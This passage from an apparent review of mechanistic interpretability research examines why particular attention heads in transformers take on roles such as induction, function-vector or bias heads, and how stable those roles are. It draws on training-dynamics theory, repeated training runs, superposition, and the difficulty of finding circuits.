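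The arrangement can also change within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set they found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times along the way. A head can therefore lose most of its role while the model's accuracy stays almost the same.

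Model size doesn't predict how many heads a task needs in any simple way either. He and colleagues tested three related models on recalling a country's capital, which all three did almost perfectly. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed three.

### Training with one head at a time

Comparing seeds shows that chance matters, but not how it favours one head over another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by switching heads off during training. The model was a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feedforward networks. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then an unlabelled character of the same kind as one of them. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the model could succeed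 only by finding the matching character and copying its label, which requires the induction mechanism.

In normal training, all eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 did so first and became the strongest. Singh and colleagues then retrained the model eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, so head 3 took the main role even though the others were capable of it.

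But the heads learned at different speeds, and Head 3 was the fastest. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads race to reduce the loss. This would explain how a small early advantage becomes a lasting difference in roles, because once the leading head has removed most of the error, the others have less to learn.

How quickly each head learns alone explains which head becomes strongest in the full model better than it explains how the others rank. Head 1 was the second strongest in the full model, even though it was the third slowest when trained alone. Across five sets of starting weights, heads that learned quickly alone tended to become strong in the full model, but the relationship was only moderately reliable. Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference. In this small model, the starting weights largely determine which head becomes strongest, and interactions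 between heads affect how the others rank.

Later heads may learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed. By itself, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences, and the other heads generally did worse than usual on those sequences, which suggests that the sequences were simply harder. But when Head 3 attended to the right place and still copied wrongly, its errors were concentrated on two of the five labels, and two later heads copied those labels almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues do not settle the question.

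The finished model also had a lot of redundancy. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven heads together. Removing Head 3 therefore barely affected the model, so an ordinary ablation could easily have missed that it was the strongest head.

### Why the timing depends on the data

Singh and colleagues also investigated why induction heads appear suddenly. They used a method called clamping, which holds one part of the computation in its finished state throughout training while the rest learns. A simplified, one-number version of their toy model shows the idea. Suppose that three parts of a circuit have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the circuit works when their product is 1:

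$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc .$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is only about 0.01, because improving one part hardly helps while the other two are weak. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises the push on $a$ to 0.9, about 90 times as strong. The long wait and then sudden improvement happen because the parts have to develop together.

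In the transformer, clamping revealed three such parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current character to the earlier one, and copying the label. When Singh and colleagues clamped everything except the copying, the model learned it smoothly. Increasing the number of different characters slowed the matching but not the copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. The data can thus explain when a role appears, though they don't determine which head takes it.

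### Changing the training text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests the influence of data in models trained on ordinary text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example contributes to a particular head. They started with a score $f$ for the head, such as how strongly an induction head raises the logit of the token it should copy. The influence of an example $z$ is then

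$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient from that example and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, both restricted to the head's own weights. Together they estimate how the head's weights would change if the example counted slightly more. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts this into a change in the head's score. A positive result means the example strengthens the head.

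Chen, Luo and Pan tested these estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters during the period when induction and previous-token heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The most influential examples for induction heads were often highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings.

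The examples selected for one induction head also affected the other induction heads in the same model, and had about ten times as much influence on them as on heads of other kinds. The effect carried over between models too. Artificial text based on the smallest model's influential examples raised the largest model's induction score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on the largest model's own examples. Repetitive text seems to make induction useful, and several heads can respond to it.

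No small set of examples was essential. The heads still developed to some extent when Chen, Luo and Pan masked 95% of the examples in the critical period, and models trained with some examples removed or repeated eventually reached similar scores. The researchers kept the original random seeds, so their experiments show how data affect the heads given one set of starting weights. The experiments leave open whether different data could have moved the role to another head.

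### Heads that change roles

A head's earlier role can also affect which role it takes later. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if a prompt gives several words with their opposites, function-vector heads help the model produce an opposite next.

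To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers could narrow down the likely function-vector heads long before they take on that role, but it would not explain why those heads became induction heads in the first place.

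Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They also consider that the changing heads may be polysemantic, and that their induction scores fall because they add functions, not because they stop doing induction. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage to the model's ability to learn tasks from examples, so the task mechanism doesn't seem to depend on heads that do both.

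Other models show similar turnover. In the study of ambiguous words, one layer-3 head mattered more early in training and the other later, which Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Wang and colleagues also found that their current-token, previous-token and induction heads had helped predict simple common sequences before taking on their final roles. An explanation of why a head has its role may therefore have to cover its whole history, not just the moment when the heads first separate.

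### What a theory could predict

No theory could derive a head's number within its layer from the architecture and the data alone. This follows from permutation symmetry. Suppose that a certain set of starting weights leads head 3 to become an induction head. If we swap the starting weights of heads 3 and 7 and train in the same way, head 7 becomes the induction head instead. Both starting points are equally probable, so the two heads have the same chance of getting the role, and so does every other head in the layer. If a layer has $H$ heads, and an average of $\bar n$ of them take a role, then

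$$P(\text{a given head takes the role}) = \frac{\bar n}{H}.$$

In the four runs by Wang and colleagues, the second layer had an average of 1.5 induction heads out of eight, so each head's estimated probability of becoming an induction head is about 19%. More data or a better theory of language might improve the estimate of the average, $\bar n$, but neither could give head 3 a higher probability than head 7.

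A theory that also took the starting weights as input could better predict which head takes a role. The work of Singh and colleagues suggests one predictor, how fast each head learns alone, but measuring this requires a separate training run for every head. A more useful theory would identify some property of the starting weights that gives a head its advantage. In the single-token model, that property is the head's initial overlap with a feature, but a language model has many features, and the heads in one layer depend on what the heads in other layers have learned.

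The symmetry doesn't extend across layers, so a theory can predict more about depth. For example, the standard induction mechanism requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which rules out an induction head in the first layer. A theory could also give probabilities for which layer a role appears in, how many heads share it, and when it appears during training. The repeated runs suggest it could predict the timing quite narrowly but would have to allow a wider range for the layer and the number of heads.

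### Bias heads in repeated runs

The bias-head studies discussed earlier don't establish whether the same pattern holds for social bias, because they mostly examined single published models rather than repeated training runs. The top gender heads moved to different layers after debiasing and further training, so their location can change, but those models had also learned from different data.

The closest evidence from repeated runs comes from another task in the study by He and colleagues, on pronoun gender. Across the ten runs of Pythia-160m, the smallest sufficient sets that their search found contained between two and four heads. This suggests that the number of heads handling gender can vary between otherwise identical models. But a model can get pronoun gender right without stereotyping anyone, so the result doesn't directly concern bias.

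*Mechanistic Data Attribution* proposes tracing biased mechanisms back to their training examples, but its retraining experiments cover only induction and previous-token heads. A more direct test would be to measure the same stereotype in each of the released Pythia runs, find the heads that contribute to it, and compare their number, layers and time of appearance. If stereotypes behave like the task with Mary and John, the runs could have similar levels of bias but different numbers of bias heads. A list of heads to remove from one run would then be useless for another, although the method of finding them might still work.

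## Why has the theory not reached large language models?

The equations that explain how heads separate hold only because the solvable models are so simple. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B, in which several groups have looked for bias heads, with the single-token model that *Specialization of softmax attention heads* and *Attention Head Specialization* both analyse.

| | Single-token model | Llama-3.1-8B |
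|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1, with no feedforward network or residual stream | 32, with both |
| Where a head reads | one learned vector per head (rank one) | learned query and key matrices of rank up to 128 |
| What a head copies | the token itself (identity value matrix) | whatever its learned value and output matrices produce |
| Data | random Gaussian vectors, one with a signal added | text |
| Features to learn | a small, fixed number | unknown |
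| Training | plain gradient descent | an adaptive optimiser, then post-training |

Other solvable models drop one or two of these simplifications. Yüksel and colleagues, for example, train the value matrices, but no solvable model comes close to dropping all the simplifications.

### What breaks in the derivation

The derivation replaces the weights with the heads' overlaps with the features and with one another. This works because the tokens are Gaussian, so the heads' scores for a token also follow a Gaussian distribution. The overlaps determine that distribution's mean and covariance, which fully specify it.

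Text does not have this property. Two heads could have scores with the same mean and variance even if one gives a high score to a single common word and almost nothing to the rest, while the other spreads its scores over thousands of words. These heads would affect the loss differently, so the overlaps no longer determine the loss and the equations no longer form a closed set.

The number of features causes a separate problem. The derivation keeps the numbers of heads and features fixed while the dimension grows without limit, which makes the randomly drawn features almost perpendicular to one another. Llama's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 features can be mutually perpendicular. If the model represents more, some must overlap, and a head that learns one of these will partly respond to the features it overlaps with.

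Rank-one heads and identity value matrices look easier to replace. With full query and key matrices, one overlap per feature no longer describes where a head attends, because the query depends on the current token. With learned value matrices, two heads can attend to the same place and copy different information, which the single-token model rules out. Catteau and colleagues say their method could handle heads of larger rank and value matrices with a fixed number of trainable parameters, but they leave the first extension to future work and don't carry out the second.

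Depth is harder. In a one-layer model, the features are there from the start. In layer 20 of Llama, the input comes from 19 earlier layers that are still learning, so the curvature $C$, which sets how fast heads separate, changes over time:

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\,\exp\!\left(\int_0^{\tau} C(s)\,ds\right).$$

In the earlier example, $C$ was 0.5 throughout and the heads separated at time 18.4. If $C$ is instead zero until an earlier layer starts to supply the feature at time 30, the heads separate at time 48.4. Predicting this requires knowing when the earlier layer learns to supply the feature, which may depend on how later layers use it.

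In a model with feedforward networks and a residual stream, it is also possible that no head specialises in a given feature, because a feedforward network handles it or the token's own vector already carries it.

The theory relies on plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, to turn equations about weights into equations about overlaps. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. In the simplest case, with one weight and no noise, a small overlap then grows by about the same amount at every step, rather than exponentially as it does under plain gradient descent. The formula for the separation time contains a logarithm because of that exponential growth, so it does not apply under Adam.

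There is direct evidence that the optimiser affects a model's internal structure. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small three-layer transformers with Adam and found that the first token's vector in the residual stream grew steadily until it was far larger than the others. When they switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, the growth disappeared, though the heads still concentrated their attention on that token.

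The solvable models don't cover post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, even though the most prominent bias-head studies use chat models. Post-training starts from trained weights instead of small random ones, and often optimises something other than next-token prediction.

The symmetry argument still holds under all of these changes, since Adam also gives identical updates to two heads with identical weights. But it doesn't show what an initial difference between heads turns into.

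### Early weights from word statistics

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to real models by working with ordinary text. The transformer it studies has several layers, a residual stream and positional encodings, but no feedforward networks and only one attention matrix per layer. It starts from very small weights and learns by plain gradient descent.

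When all the weights are small, one term of each gradient is much larger than the rest. Im and colleagues keep only that term. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output, value and attention matrices are approximately

$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar B, \qquad V \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^{\top}\bar B^{\top}, \qquad W \approx \left[3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\right]\eta^4\,\bar Q .$$

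The matrices on the right are statistics of the training text. $\bar B$ measures how often one token directly follows another, and $\bar\Phi$ measures how often one token appears anywhere before another in the context. $\bar Q$ combines the two to measure how much attending to one token helps predict what follows another.

After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the three coefficients are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. The model therefore learns word pairs first, and attention lags far behind, because directing attention doesn't help until the value and output matrices can use what the head reads.

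For the three-layer model that Im and colleagues trained on simple children's stories, the theorem guarantees a close match between predicted and learned weights for only about five steps. In practice, the match lasted much longer. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

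Im and colleagues then compared the prediction with Pythia-1.4B, which has feedforward networks and many heads per layer. Early in training, the average attention of the heads strongly resembled the prediction in every layer except the first. Later the layers diverged from it, the earlier ones first. They also compared individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 with the prediction. The heads in layer 13 spread apart fastest, so they conclude that specialisation starts in the middle layers.

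This is evidence of differentiation between three layers, not of specialisation, and the theory did not predict it. The theory gives every layer the same leading term, and it includes only one attention matrix per layer, so it can't describe differences between heads. Adding heads wouldn't be enough, because by symmetry every head in a layer would have the same leading term. Any differences between them must come from the small random starting weights and the later corrections, which the approximation leaves out.

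### What a theory of a bias head would need

Suppose that three heads in some model carry the stereotype that nurses are women. To explain this, a theory would first need to define the stereotype as a statistical feature of the training text. The word statistics of Im and colleagues are a start, but even in a simple case there is a choice about how to measure an association. Suppose "she" makes up 0.4% of a text and "cried" follows it 1% of the time, while "he" makes up 0.8% and "cried" follows it 0.5% of the time. "Cried" is then twice as likely after "she". But $\bar B$ multiplies each probability by the frequency of the first word, which gives 0.00004 for both pronouns (ignoring a tiny correction). There is no stereotype by this measure, and a model in its first training steps would score "cried" equally after either word. Many stereotypes, such as the idea that old people can't use computers,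 also can't be reduced to any one pair of words.

The theory would also need the strength of this feature relative to everything else the heads could learn. For a stereotype, that would be how much it still improves prediction once the model has learned overlapping features, such as grammatical gender and the topic of the text. Nobody seems to have measured this for a social stereotype.

Next, the theory would have to trace the feature through the layers. A stereotype might be present in the vector for "nurse" before any head acts, reach the pronoun's position through a head in layer 10 and affect the answer through a feedforward network in layer 25. Im and colleagues describe how all the layers start, but nobody has worked out how such a task then becomes divided among the layers of a language model.

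Finally, the theory would have to predict how many heads carry the stereotype. For the single-token model, Sagitova and colleagues prove that one head for each value of the signal is enough for the best possible predictions, provided that the signal takes a limited number of values and softmax normalises attention across all the heads together. For example, two features that can each be positive or negative give four combinations, so four heads are enough. But ordinary models normalise each head separately, and nobody knows how many values a stereotype takes. Since repeated runs of Pythia-160m needed anywhere from one to five heads for the same name-completion task, the theory should also give probabilities for different numbers of heads instead of predicting a single number.

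Of the four, only the definition exists for real text, and only for simple associations between words.

### Why deep models favour the first token

Theorists have had more success explaining tendencies that all heads share. One is position bias, where a model favours information in certain parts of its input.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces position bias to causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Take three tokens, and let each attend equally to every token it can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each. In the second layer it reads from all three again, but the second and third tokens now contain some of the first. The first token's share of the third therefore grows from 33% after one layer to 61% after two and 79% after three. Wu and colleagues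 prove that with enough layers the share approaches 100%, whatever the words are.

Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens pull the other way. If each step of distance lowers the attention score by $m$, the most influential token after $t$ layers is approximately

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

positions back. With $m = 0.5$, this is about 18 tokens back for 12 layers and 37 for 24, so depth still shifts influence towards the start. In experiments where the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more.

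The theory leaves out the residual stream, through which each token also keeps its own vector. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add it in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. If each of the three tokens keeps half of its own content at every layer and takes the other half from attention, the third token after two layers consists of 32% first token, 24% second and 44% third, so the middle token contributes least. They find such U-shaped profiles more generally, and suggest that these help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text. They also show that influence need not collapse onto the first token in very deep networks. Whether it does depends on how much mixing accumulates over the layers.

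Training data also matters, since accuracy in Wu and colleagues' experiments dipped in the middle only when the training data favoured answers at both ends. The theory can still support some conclusions about large models, whatever their heads have learned, because the mask applies to every head. For the same reason, it can't distinguish one head from another, and Wu and colleagues prove their results for networks with only one head per layer.

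*The underlying structures of self-attention* reports that training a model to predict the next token makes its attention matrices directional, whereas training it to fill in blanks makes them more symmetric. The researchers confirmed this pattern in models including Llama 3 and Mistral, but the finding is about attention matrices in general and doesn't explain why one head differs from another.

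### Why heads go dormant

Theory has also explained how a head can be active on some inputs and do almost nothing on others. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one head on an artificial language. In this language, the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, the model must repeat the character before the trigger. The feedforward network learned the ordinary pairs, and the head learned to copy.

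Softmax makes this difficult because the head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing to contribute. During training, the head came to put most of its attention on the start-of-text token, whose value vector shrank until copying it added almost nothing. These changes reinforce each other because a smaller value vector makes the start token safer to attend to, and more attention to the token increases the pressure on its value vector to shrink.

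For a simplified version of the model, Guo and colleagues prove that the attention score of the start token grows as half the logarithm of training time $t$. If the text has $M$ other tokens with scores of zero, the start token's share of the attention is then about

$$\frac{\sqrt t}{\sqrt t + M}.$$

With ten other tokens, this is 50% at time 100 and 91% at time 10,000. The proof assumes that the rest of the model has already learned its part, and it analyses the attention scores and the values one at a time.

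The same pattern appears in large models. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends mostly to the start token on Wikipedia articles but spreads its attention widely on computer code. Removing it raised the loss considerably on code but hardly at all on Wikipedia. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, attention to such tokens rose during training while their value vectors shrank, as predicted. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

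*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) shows that a softmax transformer can solve some tasks only by forming an attention sink, however it is trained. In one such task, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer could output zero by setting the values of ordinary tokens to zero, but then it couldn't average them at the trigger. It therefore has to put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger. If the attention weights don't have to add up to one, the model can solve the task without a sink.

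For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees that this happens somewhere but doesn't identify the layer or position, which is roughly what permutation symmetry would lead us to expect. Similarly, Guo and colleagues explain how a head can become dormant on Wikipedia text, but not why head 25 became the one that responds to code.

Their work does suggest a test of Han and colleagues' bias-head dormancy hypothesis. If the bias heads go dormant when a model reasons step by step, they should attend mostly to the start token, or a similar one, and add little to the residual stream. Researchers could check this without masking anything.

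### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Other theoretical work studies how much computation it takes to find the components behind a behaviour in a trained model. The heads of Llama-3.1-8B form about 9.3 trillion sets of five. Testing them all at a thousand sets per second would take nearly 300 years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that no algorithm can efficiently solve many versions of the circuit discovery problem on every network, under standard assumptions in computer science. Many versions remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. The proofs concern simple feedforward networks, but adding attention is unlikely to make the general problem easier.

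The problem is easier if a circuit only has to be minimal in a weaker sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four senses of minimal and illustrates them with a toy network that has six components and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network's output is the exclusive-or of its components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and it always equals $x_2$. The first component alone computes $x_2$, so it is the smallest possible circuit. But the second and fourth components together also compute $x_2$, and neither does so alone. Both circuits are correct, and they share no components. A search that finds one of them hasn't found the only circuit, and the same could be true of a search that finds a set of bias heads.

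The weakest sense of minimality requires only that the circuit works and that removing at least one of its components breaks it. If the 1,024 heads are listed in any order, keeping all of them works and keeping none fails, so at some point in the list adding one head makes the circuit work. A binary search finds such a point in ten tests. To ensure that every head is necessary, the method that Hadad and colleagues describe can take on the order of a million tests, and even then it might be possible to remove two heads together without breaking the circuit. They also provide algorithms that certify a circuit over a continuous range of inputs instead of a sample, but they demonstrate these on image models, not language models.

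These worst-case hardness results rule out a fast method that always succeeds, but a fast method could still work well on the networks that training produces. Companies plan good delivery routes every day, even though finding the best route is hard in the same sense. The results are about searching a finished network, so they don't address how heads acquire their roles during training. In practice, they mean that when a search reports a small set of heads, a smaller set or an entirely different one may work as well.

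### Are large models too complex to explain?

Researchers often justify the lack of a theory by saying that large models are too complex to analyse, which is partly true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, points out that the relevant computations may be spread over many components. It also notes that most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, whereas complex behaviours unfold over many (a biased answer can be a whole paragraph long).

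This complexity explains why the theory is missing, but it doesn't support the claim that a few heads drive a bias. That claim has to rest on experiments, and whether experiments are enough without a theory is a separate question. If anything, complexity counts against the claim, because a stereotype is less likely to be found in just five of 1,024 heads if the model spreads its computations over many components.

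Complexity does not show that a theory is out of reach, either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and presents explaining how and why those mechanisms form as a large opportunity. Some of the missing steps are specific. Theorists could extend the single-token model to heads of higher rank, as Catteau and colleagues suggest, or to two layers with several heads each. They could also add heads to the model of Im and colleagues and work out the corrections to the leading term, where the heads would begin to differ.

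## Is the specialisation of heads a finding or an assumption?

A theory of why heads specialise is worth having only if heads do specialise. A sceptic could object that researchers have assumed this without showing it, and the argument would run as follows:

1. Researchers decide in advance to study heads, and not some smaller or larger part of the model.
2. They score the heads on a narrow set of prompts built around one task.
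3. They name the highest-scoring heads after that task.
4. Other researchers cite the named heads as evidence that heads specialise, and give this as their reason for studying heads.

If researchers only ranked heads by score and reported the highest, they would report specialised heads whether or not any existed, because some head always scores highest. Suppose the scores of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were pure noise from a normal distribution. The highest would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and would look like an impressive outlier to anyone who looked only at that head. In a model with 1,024 heads, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

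In *HydraHead*, for example, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) redesign attention head by head, and they justify this partly by pointing to earlier studies that found specialised heads. They cite Michel and colleagues as showing that a small fraction of heads accounts for most of a model's capability in many tasks. That claim is stronger than the original result. When Michel and colleagues removed many heads together, performance fell sharply long before only a small fraction was left.

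*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that very few heads matter for a capability, which lets its method search for them efficiently. This is a reasonable way to save computation, and researchers can still check the heads it finds by removing them. But because the method assumes a small set, finding one is not evidence that the capability is concentrated in a few heads.

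Still, the argument is circular only if the tests can't fail, and they do fail. D'Souza found heads whose outputs revealed stereotypes, but switching off the most informative neurons in those outputs barely changed the model's behaviour. The audit of DiffHeads found no selection of heads that credibly reduced unfairness. The objection is stronger against the inference from "this head matters for this task" to "this task is what the head does".

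### Heads with several jobs

Researchers who test a head on one task can't discover its other tasks. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 small without choosing a task first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a long list. People can often describe what activates a feature, such as text that is part of a question.

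The researchers trained one autoencoder on the combined head outputs of each attention layer. Each feature's direction $d_i$ then consists of one slice per head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

If the slices for three heads have lengths 6, 3 and 1, the heads' shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and read examples of text that activated them. All ten features were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

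The researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps complete web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. If they had tested only the digit prompts, they would have called it a digit-copying head and had a convincing ablation as evidence.

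The 90% figure is rough because it depends on human judgements about which features are related. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads whose pattern wasn't visible in ten features. They could also have wrongly counted some heads as single-purpose, since ten related features don't rule out an unrelated eleventh.

Studies of other models have also found heads that do more than one thing. Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim described a polysemantic head in a four-layer transformer in 2023. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that continue an ordered series, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". One of these heads also helps to form acronyms, which has no obvious connection to counting. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares heads across several languages and translation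 problems, and reports some "general-purpose" heads that help with quite different problems.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) also does without prompts, using a head's weights to work out which relations it can implement, such as linking a country to its capital. Heads often implemented several relations, sometimes from different categories such as knowledge and translation. Covering more than one category was less common in Llama-3.1-8B, at 11% of heads. For a given relation, many heads implemented it to varying degrees, instead of a few scoring high and the rest low. This result doesn't support the idea that each relation has its own few heads, although a few could still dominate in practice, because weights don't show how much the model relies on each head.

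### Jobs that several heads share

Several heads can also share a single job. *Attention superposition* is the hypothesis that heads share jobs in this way while each takes part in several, so that a layer can do more jobs than it has heads.

In the phrases "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps", the model has to attend from the current word ("in", "at" or "under") back to "keep", and then predict a different next word each time. One head can't do this for all three phrases, because what it copies depends on the token it attends to, which is always "keep". The current word only affects how strongly the head attends.

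Three heads could take one phrase each, but two are enough. Suppose that when head A reads "keep", it adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "wraps". Head B adds 4 to "bay" and 3 to "wraps". The model can then arrange the attention like this:

| Current word | A attends to "keep" | B attends to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | yes | no | **4** | 0 | 3 |
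| at | no | yes | 0 | **4** | 3 |
| under | yes | yes | 4 | 4 | **6** |

The right word always scores highest, although "wraps" wrongly gets three points after "in" and "at". Neither head can produce "keep under wraps" by itself. If we remove head A, the model predicts "bay" after "under", because head B gives "bay" 4 and "wraps" only 3. A researcher who tested head A only on "keep … in" would find that removing it destroys the prediction, and might well name it the "keep in mind" head.

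Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports this kind of arrangement in small one-layer models trained on artificial sequences. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) made a model compress five known attention functions into two heads. The functions ended up in superposition when each copied only a few kinds of information, but showed little sign of it when each copied many.

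Anthropic asks readers to treat both reports like preliminary results from a lab meeting. The forum page of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a project that built on the first report, cautions readers of the reports that a model can spread an algorithm over several heads without squeezing in more functions than would normally fit. The researchers may just not have understood the algorithm.

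For real language models, the most direct evidence comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of tiny heads that each write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 tiny heads replace a layer's 12 original heads, and 64 are active on each token. The researchers hope that each tiny head does one recognisable thing, such as continuing a repeated last name.

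The researchers then worked out how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted how many heads it takes to account for more than 90% of the unit. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter came from two, and the rest came from three or more. (The paper's main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown.) Even the units that come from a single head have to share it, because 64 units are active on each token and there are only 12 heads, which makes about five units per head.

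This is evidence for superposition if the units are the model's real building blocks, which is uncertain. Training forces the units to be narrow and rarely active, so it would split a naturally broad function across several units. Units also share query and key matrices in groups of 64, and He, Wang and colleagues worry that this may prevent researchers from understanding each unit independently.

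Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found signs of superposition in a different way. They trained a similar model, with eight heads per layer, on the same kind of character-labelling task as in their earlier work on induction heads, but each character kept the same label throughout training. By the end, the model had memorised the labels of 12,800 kinds of character. Its second-layer heads attended to the memorised label in the input and copied it.

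On average these heads all seemed to do the same thing, and none did it perfectly, with attention to the right label levelling off at around 80%. The researchers sharpened one head's attention, so that it concentrated more on whichever label it already attended to most. This improved the model's performance on the task when that head was the only active one in its layer, but often made it worse when all eight were active.

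A change that improves a head in isolation can harm the whole, which wouldn't happen if the heads' contributions were independent and just added together. Singh and colleagues suggest that the layer stores its 12,800 associations in superposition, because eight heads with eight dimensions each are too small to store them separately. They call this explanation "somewhat speculative", and it concerns a toy model, but it is a reason to distrust any score that measures heads one at a time.

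### Do the labels hold up on new inputs?

If a head's role is real, the head should get the same label when tested on new examples. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) labelled the heads of five Pythia models by their attention patterns as the models copied from an earlier sequence. They called a head a previous-token head, for example, if it gave more than 20% of its attention to the previous token and this pattern clearly dominated the others. When they repeated the labelling on fresh samples, 77% to 87% of the heads kept their label.

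Given how common each label was, two unrelated labellings would agree on between 31% and 52% of heads. The observed agreement is higher, so the labels clearly measure something. But between 35% and 67% of the heads, depending on the model, had the label for attending to the start of the text, as dormant heads do. The overall figure could therefore hide much less stability in the more interesting roles.

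*Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) suggests that a head's label can change with the prompt. The study classified the shape of each head's attention on 20 prompts in three models. Heads that mostly attended to the start of the text got their usual label 96% to 99% of the time, while the other heads got theirs only 64% to 74%. These labels describe the shape of attention rather than its function, so a head could do the same job on two prompts and still get different labels.

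The labels also depend on the thresholds and definitions used. When Bayat Makou and colleagues halved or doubled their thresholds, between 7% and 35% of the labels changed. They had labelled a head as an induction head if it attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The usual definition requires attention to the token after that occurrence, and switching to that definition changed the labels of about 13% of all heads.

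Sometimes the selected heads are stable across random seeds but still specific to the test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads under several conditions, with five seeds for each. It selected the same single head every time in the FRONT condition and the same 12 heads every time in the BACK condition. The FRONT head wasn't one of those 12, which repeating one condition with new seeds would not have revealed.

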